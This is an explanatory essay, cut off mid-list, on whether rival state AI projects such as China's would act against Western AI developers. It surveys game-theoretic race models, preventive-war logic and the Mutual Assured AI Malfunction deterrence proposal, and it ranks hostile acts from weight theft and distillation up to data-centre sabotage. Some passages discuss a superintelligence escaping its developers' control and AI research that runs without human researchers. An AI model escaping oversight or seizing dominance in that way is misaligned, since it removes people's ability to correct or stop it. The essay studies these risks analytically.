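# Whether rival state AI projects would be hostile to Western AI developers

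## What a rival state AI project is, and what would count as hostility

A rival state AI project is an advanced AI development effort run, directed or heavily backed by a government that competes strategically with the United States and its allies. China is the main case. Western AI developers are the companies that build the most capable models in the United States and allied countries, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

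Western AI developers and their governments are now making decisions that depend partly on whether rival state projects would act against those developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that American developers can slow down for safety's sake only as far as their lead over "CCP-associated projects" allows (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Qian quotes that argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, partly because the answer depends on what one expects a rival to do if it takes the lead, or to do to a company that is ahead of it.

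### How much state there is in a state project

"CCP-associated" can describe many degrees of state involvement. The fullest would be a laboratory that the government owns, staffs and directs. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

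National Data Group, a state-owned company that Beijing founded in October 2026, is a recent Chinese example at this end of the range. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang called it a strategic decision at the highest level of the state, according to the Russian-language report *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026). It is an imperfect example because its announced job is to pool the country's data and supply it to industry, not to train a frontier model. Qian doubts that such data gives China much of an advantage, since Chinese and American laboratories do their basic training on largely the same internet text, and raw data is hard to turn into the specialised material that later training needs.

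In a directed national programme, the government sets goals and steers resources while many separate organisations do the work. China's AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, is one example. At a press conference in December 2026, officials said that the ministry of industry would concentrate on advanced chips and basic algorithms, and that China had more than 6,600 core AI companies, according to 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The United States has its own programme, the Genesis Mission, which pools national AI infrastructure for scientific research. Donald Trump's order creating it describes the country as being in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*.

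Private firms under state influence are the hardest to classify. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes nominally commercial Chinese companies that have deep military and intelligence ties, draw on global supply chains and research networks, and pass on what they learn for strategic uses. The paper raises the question of whether a partnership with Alibaba or Tencent, two of the largest Chinese technology companies, is ordinary commerce or a security threat, and there is no general answer. Scholars also disagree about how to describe China's AI system as a whole. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) lists "frugal innovation", "self-reliance" and state control among the labels in use, and prefers "managed pluralism".

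A company based in China is therefore a state project only to the extent that the government directs or funds its work. If a state laboratory steals a model, the state is responsible, but blaming the state for a private company's theft requires evidence that an official asked for it or at least knew about it.

The degree of state involvement can also change. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the present American arrangement of private development with little regulation "Light-Touch". They see no credible way for it to last once AI becomes important to armies and economies. In one path they describe, the US starts a national project that tries to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as middling under the present arrangement and high under a national project. These ratings are their own judgement, not based on measurement, but they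 suggest that a rival's behaviour may depend on how involved Western governments are in AI development.

### Which states count as rivals

In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress the official American list of rival states. She said that the governments of China, Russia and North Korea all regard the United States as a rival and a possible enemy, and she described Iran as a long-standing adversary then in active conflict with it (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). From China's perspective, though, the rival AI project is the one in California.

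Most of the evidence is about China because it is the only country on the list with AI companies near the frontier. Gabbard called it "the most capable competitor in this field". Qian finds that Chinese models are consistently months behind American ones on general capability benchmarks, so China is a real rival but still has something to gain by copying.

Russia, Iran and North Korea matter for a different reason, which is that a state can attack an AI company without building frontier AI itself. Gabbard told the committee that these three countries and China will keep trying to break into American government and private networks, and that China and Russia are the most persistent. North Korea has no competitive model to protect, but it has a considerable ability to steal from companies. Its hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone.

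### From closed markets to armed attack

A hostile act is one meant to take from, exclude, weaken or damage a developer by means other than offering a better or cheaper product. For example, Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has been testing a new version of its assistant LingGuang to compete with Meta's personal agent Muse, according to *Chinese tech giants accelerate development of personal AI agents* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. If LingGuang won over all of Muse's users by being better or cheaper, Ant would not have acted with hostility, even though Meta would suffer badly.

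What remains falls into a rough order of severity:

1. Exclusion from markets. A government bars a developer from selling in its territory, or cuts it off from something it needs to buy. The developer loses customers or supplies and keeps everything it already has.
2. Theft and copying. Somebody takes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so has the model. Or somebody trains a second model on the first one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and gets some of its abilities. The developer still has its model but has lost some or all of the advantage of having it alone.
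3. Intrusion. Somebody enters the developer's networks without permission and keeps the access. This ranks above copying because the same access can later serve for destruction. Gabbard mentioned both uses: collecting intelligence, and creating "options for future disruption".
4. Sabotage. Somebody corrupts a training run, wipes the weights or cuts the power to a data centre.
5. Armed attack. A state strikes data centres, chip factories or the people who work in them.

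The rungs are ordered by how much harm an act can do, not by how likely it is. One operation can fall on several rungs, since a thief who takes weights has often broken in first, and it is then recorded at the highest. The top rungs are also hard to separate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses a scenario in which governments plan to bomb each other's data centres and semiconductor factories, and warns that such moves "blur the line between economic denial and armed conflict".

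The same scale applies to Western governments. To a Chinese developer, American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, are exclusion from a market, whatever their security justification. The US government has applied them unevenly and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, has repeatedly loosened them, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

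Hostility to a company can exist without hostility to its government, and vice versa. A Chinese firm may copy an American model to save money, with no interest in the balance of power, while a foreign intelligence service may break into the same company to learn what the Pentagon is buying. But a rival government may not distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons. The US government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, and has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. It may draw closer to the companies later. And adversaries may believe the ties are close when they aren't. After DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state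 power. If this view is common in Beijing, a developer that has never worked for its government could still be a target.

Evidence about motive is also easy to confuse with evidence about ability. American intelligence agencies watch for changes in an adversary's "intent and capabilities" (Annual Threat Assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), but a third kind of evidence is also needed, which is conduct, or what a state has actually done. Gabbard's statement that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030 is about motive, and that motive is not hostile in itself, because a country can take the lead by making better models. Skill at hacking shows ability but not motive. Qian complains that American commentators regularly mistake Chinese plans for achievements, which confuses motive with ability. Conduct is the best evidence of the three, but it covers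 only acts that somebody detected and traced, and it comes from a period when no state had much reason to fear that a rival's AI could overpower it.

### Why a state that wants only safety might still attack

That fear depends on the claim that AI could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues explain how this might happen soon after AGI. AI systems would help build better AI systems and better chips, and those systems would do the same job faster, so progress would keep accelerating. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether it will happen. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

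On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but kept the existing legal definition of AI (full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Official American documents from after that date may therefore use the term for ordinary software. In the debate about rivalry between states, "superintelligence" still has its older and much stronger meaning.

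A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest add that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely. The military worry is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after a first strike. An AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, would take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

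There are good reasons to doubt that winning a race to AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat schemes to gain one even if a superintelligence ran them. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead before its holder could use it. This doubt bears directly on hostility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's colleagues on that paper, observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner gets no decisive advantage. But Patell and Guest argue that the danger can be real even if the advantage is impossible, because a government that believes its survival is at stake may act on that belief.

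Two governments can get to that point without either wanting anything from the other. International relations has an old name for this, the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes a response. Suppose two states are each content with what they have. The first trains an AI to find flaws in software so that it can repair its own power grid. The same AI could find flaws in its neighbour's grid, and the neighbour can't know that nobody will use it that way. So the neighbour breaks into the laboratory to see what it has, and leaves itself a way back in as a precaution. The first state discovers the break-in, takes it for the start of an attack and cuts off the neighbour's supply of chips. Both states have now committed hostile acts for defensive reasons.

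AI may make this worse than tanks or missiles do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them rush. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

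Official language can also make a rival seem hostile. Since January 2025, it has been American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (executive order, Federal Register, 2025). The order lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as its purposes, but a planner in Beijing might reasonably pay more attention to the word "dominance".

### Four explanations to test

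If a rival state project acts against a Western developer, there are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations.

One explanation is that hostility comes from the nature of the regime. Amodei's argument, which distinguishes democracies from autocracies, leans toward this view. If it is right, hostile acts should continue at much the same rate whatever Western governments do, and concessions should do very little to reduce them. Democracies with the same abilities and fears should behave noticeably better.

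Another view is that hostility follows from the competition, whoever the rival is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that any opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, and their reasoning applies whether or not that state is communist. On this view, Washington would use much the same methods against a Chinese developer that was pulling ahead, and hostility on both sides should grow as winning looks more valuable and closer.

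A third possibility is that rivals are responding to Western acts. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting on a race. If rivals are responding, hostile acts should follow export controls and declarations of dominance, and become less common when those do. But this is hard to test, because each side can usually find an earlier provocation by the other.

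Finally, most Chinese AI development is commercial. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If Chinese companies are competing for customers in a similar way, they would probably copy whatever is useful, from domestic competitors as readily as from OpenAI. They would have little use for sabotage, which is expensive and brings in no revenue.

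These four explanations are compatible, and all of them might apply to the theft of a single model. Each might also explain a different part of the scale, with commercial motives driving most of the copying and fear driving any attack on a data centre.

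## What formal models of AI races show about enmity and risk

Several researchers have used game theory to study how hostility would affect a race for advanced AI. Their models are simplified contests with a few players, a short list of choices, and a number for how much each player values each outcome. The researchers then calculate what each player would do if it expected its rivals to calculate just as carefully. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

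Most of these models include a number for enmity, meaning how much a player minds its rival winning. Modelers choose this number rather than measure it, so nobody can learn from the models whether China is hostile to American developers. The models can show how much damage a given amount of enmity would do, and how far that damage depends on other things, such as the size of the leader's lead.

### A race between two teams

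Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race that later models have extended. It has four steps:

1. Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. A random draw gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
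4. The winner turns on its AI. With probability s it works. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone.

"Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and his co-authors, gives a team a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out values above 1, so its results don't apply to a government that would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

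Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's lead Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by being less careful, which means taking a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard gets 1 − e when it does, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). So the laggard stays behind as long as

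s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Laggard's payoff from staying behind | Laggard's payoff from overtaking |
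|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader is as careful as it can be before the laggard would rather overtake.

This calculation includes the laggard's enmity but not the leader's. A leader with no ill will would cut its precautions just as far, because it has to stay ahead of a hostile rival. If a Western developer is leading, a rival's hostility can therefore make that developer more dangerous, even if the rival does nothing to it.

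Safety also depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so doubling the lead helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a developer can slow down only as far as its lead allows. But the same lead allows much more caution against a mild rival than against a bitter one. Nobody knows how to convert a lead measured in months into a number on this scale, so the percentages are only illustrations.

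### More teams and more information

To get the overall risk before anybody knows who is ahead, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. They do this for three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The maximum capability μ matters here because it sets how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Risk falls as μ rises, and when μ is close to zero no team takes any precautions at all. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

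| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams, the best two are likely to be close in capability, so the winner has less room for caution. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. The general result implies that a new state project could increase the danger even if it were no more hostile than the companies already competing, and that rivalry among American companies contributes to the danger.

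Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, because they then have little reason to take risks. If teams do know their own capabilities, revealing them to each other is slightly more dangerous than keeping them secret at an enmity of e = 1 in the table, and slightly safer at e = 0.5.

One weakness of this model is that the team with the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove this assumption. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety level, and give state 1 the following chance of winning:

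P(1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number m is called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 62% of the time if m is 5, and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level again approaches Δ/e, so the 2013 result is a special case of this model. The laggard's safety level in that limit is (1 − e) times the leader's, so at maximum enmity (e = 1) the laggard takes no precautions.

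More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the laggard stops trying, or that they are nearly level, in which case both cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate an example with enmity at 0.9, in which openness is safer than secrecy while decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They expect early research to be less decisive than the final stage of a race, so openness would reduce risk at first but increase it near the end.

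The paper's historical example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a huge arsenal but didn't show it, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when Washington discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the theory, but it was chosen to illustrate the theory, so it is a weak test. The boast also had the opposite effect to the one Moscow intended, and exaggerated claims about AI progress by either side could backfire in the same way.

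In another version of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause a disaster too, since countries test a technology many times before anyone wins. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If the race is also very decisive, the risk can reach its maximum while enmity is still low. Better relations would reduce the risk in such a race, but a modest improvement might do little.

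### When a rival is behind but still has a chance

In the races described so far, a bigger lead makes the leader safer whenever both sides can see it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different answer by adding time. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In every period, each state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is risky, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both sides −1. Again e is less than 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

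*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that a laggard catching up can either raise or lower the total risk, depending on enmity and the quality of the laggard's technology. This is the paper's most important result for relations with a rival. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology isn't much good, the laggard waits until it has caught up to deploy anything, so danger increases as the gap closes. But if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys it at once because it expects to lose otherwise. If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the total risk goes down.

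Which case applies depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's inferior technology ends the race. When this product is above a certain threshold, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Below the threshold, a tie is more dangerous, unless the product is so low that both states wait for the safe version and there is no risk. The proof requires some conditions on the other parameters, such as the weaker version being fairly safe, but the paper's simulations suggest that the pattern is more general.

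A leader who sees a desperate laggard also has a reason to hurry, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. Both sides may therefore deploy early, although both would prefer that neither did.

This complicates the case for holding a rival back. If a hostile rival is too far behind to have a chance, it gives up and the race is fairly safe. A policy that leaves it only somewhat behind, with systems good enough to gamble on, might create the most dangerous race. Whether Chinese developers are in that position depends on how decisive a lead of several months would be, and on how bad Beijing thinks losing would be. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard catch up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since enmity is the only factor in their model that can always be reduced without making things worse.

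Safer technology, by contrast, can increase the total chance of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If engineers bring the risk below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises. This is less of a concern at higher enmity, because the states would deploy that version anyway and safety research makes doing so less dangerous. These results assume the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states might do worse.

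As a possible way to prevent a race, *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without enforcement. But when the reward for being first is high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain ranges.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

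Much of the policy debate uses a simpler game with only two choices, racing or holding back. The best-known version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, applies this game to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* uses the following payoffs to represent how supporters of racing see the situation. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

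| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, and B races for the same reason. Each ends up with 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Promises don't help, since each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

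Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Their payoffs are these (their own table lists the players in the opposite order):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. But if B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. Two states that distrust each other can therefore get stuck racing.

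Restraint is therefore stable only on the assumption that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. How bad it is to be left behind affects only how much trust a state needs. Let p be the chance that B holds back. In the trust dilemma, A expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, p would have to be greater than 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, which is right for their numbers but depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10.

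A state that races alone gets a payoff of only 2 because its rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of the AI, and whoever controlled the AI might use it to seize power at home. The paper argues that these dangers follow from the usual reason for racing, which is that superintelligence would overpower any military. Fear of a rival's attack can therefore keep a state from racing at all, whereas in the 2013 model enmity made the leader less careful.

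I find the argument strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would be that powerful and that the other side could not steal or stop it. It is weaker against a government that expects to control its AI and finish before anyone can react.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of this in which Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Restraint becomes attractive only when something lowers the chance that China will build one. Restraint also requires both governments, because if one believes that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and the other will then race too.

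*Against racing to AGI* challenges the prisoner's dilemma in a different way. After arguing that a race is dangerous and that winning may not bring dominance, the paper lowers the payoff from mutual racing to 1 and the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Racing and restraint are then equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races. On these figures, a state with any doubt about its rival should therefore race. Restraint is the better response to a rival that holds back only if racing alone is worth less than 3.

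### Newer models and the size of the shared danger

Models from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether states would race, mostly because their assumptions about the prize and the shared danger differ.

The simplest model is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), where a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's. The paper assumes that ψ, the "rivalry coefficient", is greater than zero, which amounts to assuming enmity. It concludes that competition forces every country to neglect safety. However, the security formula subtracts nothing for a catastrophe. In this model, safety work only slows a country's own progress, so the country would neglect it even if ψ were zero.

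*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which faster deployment makes a catastrophe more likely. It finds a "suicide region" where players still rush to deploy, even though they expect to lose on average by doing so. The winner takes nearly everything and the risk is global, so a player who waits gives up the prize and remains exposed to the risk from its rival's deployment. This is the main difference from the trust dilemma, in which holding back is valuable because the rival is likely to hold back too.

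In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium and a race. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage, so W has the same effect as enmity. The paper sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, 0.85 means an 85% chance that a racer's victory is safe, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. With W at 1, racing alone is worth 0.62 and a joint moratorium 0.50, so each country is tempted to race. With W at 0.2, racing alone is worth 0.84 and the moratorium 0.90. The two options are worth the same when W is about 0.47. Below that point, a country can prefer restraint without any goodwill toward its rival, as long as it believes losing would be tolerable.

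Whether rivals keep an agreement also depends on how quickly cheating would be detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to an agreement and 0 to a catastrophe, and considers how likely the first state to cheat would be to win the resulting race. That chance may be close to 50% if detection is fast, and much higher if the state can build up a lead in secret. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the cheater has a 50% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9, slightly less than keeping the agreement. If that chance is 90%, cheating is worth 1.62. Better verification can therefore sustain an agreement without making either side less hostile.

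A larger shared danger generally makes cooperation easier, provided that the players believe in it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of AGI games for RAND and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for slower development, reaches a compatible result for two competing firms. Each firm chooses its speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the type studied keeps two equally advanced firms at a slower pace permanently. The firms in this model lose profits in a disaster and need not wish each other harm, so a race by itself is poor evidence of hostility.

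### Where enmity could come from

Emery-Xu and colleagues name two sources of enmity. The first is existing rivalry between states. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. The second is a technology so powerful that losing the race is dangerous whoever wins. With a less powerful technology, such as a new fighter jet, even bitter rivals would probably not cut many corners, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

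A different government in Beijing might be much less of a threat if enmity comes from an old quarrel or from the nature of a regime. But if enmity comes from how much the winner stands to gain, talk of dominance would make the other side more hostile, whoever governs there. Katzke and Futerman make this point about Amodei's earlier proposal that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which they think gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

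Models can also include regime type separately from enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies, on the grounds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, a race that includes an autocracy is more dangerous, partly because a democracy becomes less careful when it faces a careless rival. But the difference between regimes is again an assumption, and evidence about casualties in war may not apply to AI laboratories.

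A larger limitation is that these models leave out hostile acts. In the races modelled by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, a player can hurt its rival only by winning or by causing a disaster that hurts everyone. It can't steal the leader's AI model, break into its network or bomb its data centre. A laggard with those options might not need to gamble on unsafe AI. Whether it would attack depends on factors that these models also omit, such as the chance of failure and the likely retaliation.

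## When a lagging state would attack: the argument over preventive sabotage

A state that is losing a race can try to stop the leader instead of overtaking it. A preventive attack is one made now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Such attacks are puzzling at first, because war is destructive for both sides. Two governments that foresee a shift in power could agree in advance to divide what they dispute roughly as a war would have, and both would avoid that destruction.

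James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a rising state and a declining one might fail to agree on terms that avoid war, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the explanation. The rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but the declining state knows that nothing will hold its rival to that promise later. This commitment problem can lead to war between governments that bear each other no malice. An American president might sincerely promise that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes, but Beijing would have to trust every later president as well.

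Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. This would be hardest if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to trample them, though perhaps still feasible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Even a partly believable promise could help, since it only has to keep rivals' fear below the level at which they would attack. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. That help could come too late, because a rival may be most tempted to attack before the AGI exists.

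### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. One state is rising, so it would win a war today with probability p₁ and a war tomorrow with the higher probability p₂. The winner of a war gets the prize from then on. Fighting lowers the declining state's payoff by c_D and the rising state's by c_R.

If the declining state fights today, it has a 1 − p₁ chance of winning both prizes, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − p₁) − c_D.

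If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole prize, which is 1. Tomorrow the rising state could get p₂ − c_R by fighting and won't accept less, so the declining state can hope for at most 1 − p₂ + c_R. It therefore prefers war today if

2(1 − p₁) − c_D > 1 + (1 − p₂ + c_R), which simplifies to p₂ − 2p₁ > c_D + c_R.

Suppose AI would raise the rising state's chance of winning from 30% to 95%. The left side is then 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, and the choice depends on how much war costs:

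| Cost of war | Declining state's payoff from war today | Its best possible payoff from peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each side | 1.3 | 1.15 | War |
| 1 for each side (nuclear scale) | 0.4 | 2 | Peace |

If each state loses 0.1 by fighting, a war today would give the declining state 1.3 in total and the rising state 0.5. Both would be better off with a peaceful division of 1.4 and 0.6. But the declining state can receive at most 1 today, so the rising state would have to hand over the other 0.4 tomorrow and keep 0.6, when it could get 0.85 by fighting. The rising state would break the agreement, so the declining state attacks today.

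If war costs each state 1, the rising state would lose more than it could win from a war tomorrow, so it might concede everything. Even if the rising state took the whole prize instead, the declining state would still have got 1 from peace, more than the 0.4 it expects from war.

These results depend on how far power would shift. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. In one of the papers, Fearon doubts that it would. If AI raised the rising state's chance of winning only to 60%, the left side of the condition would be zero, and war today would not be worthwhile, however small the losses from fighting.

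The example also assumes that the declining state would probably win a war today. If the two states were evenly matched, p₂ would have to be greater than 1, so war could never be the better choice in this version. China might not have that advantage over the United States, and Russia is even less likely to. But the new balance of power might last much longer than one period. If it lasted for four, war today would be the better choice even at costs of 1 each, with a payoff of 2.5 against 2.2. A government that expected something worth having to survive a nuclear war could therefore see a permanent loss of power as worse.

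A declining state can gain from covert sabotage even when it wouldn't gain from open war. Suppose that in peacetime the states divide the prize according to their odds in a war. The declining state then gets 0.7 of the prize if the balance stays as it is and 0.05 if it shifts, so preventing the shift is worth 0.65. An operation with a 30% chance of doing that is worth 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If the operation costs 0.02 and retaliation would do harm worth 1, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance of retaliation is below 17.5%. If better security cut the operation's chance of success to 5%, even a 2% chance of retaliation would deter the attacker.

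### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states would use preventive sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a form of deterrence in which states don't bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

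The argument for expecting preventive sabotage starts from a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the lagging state's survival, so it would rather disable the project than wait.

This reasoning does not depend on the rival's form of government. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even allies would have reason to worry about a project that might escape control. MAIM is therefore close to the view that competition causes hostility, whoever the rival is.

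Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this work made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival a few months behind at the start might then be unable to catch up.

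A state that wanted to stop such a project could choose from several levels of action:

1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes the project fail or produce a worse AI without revealing who was responsible.
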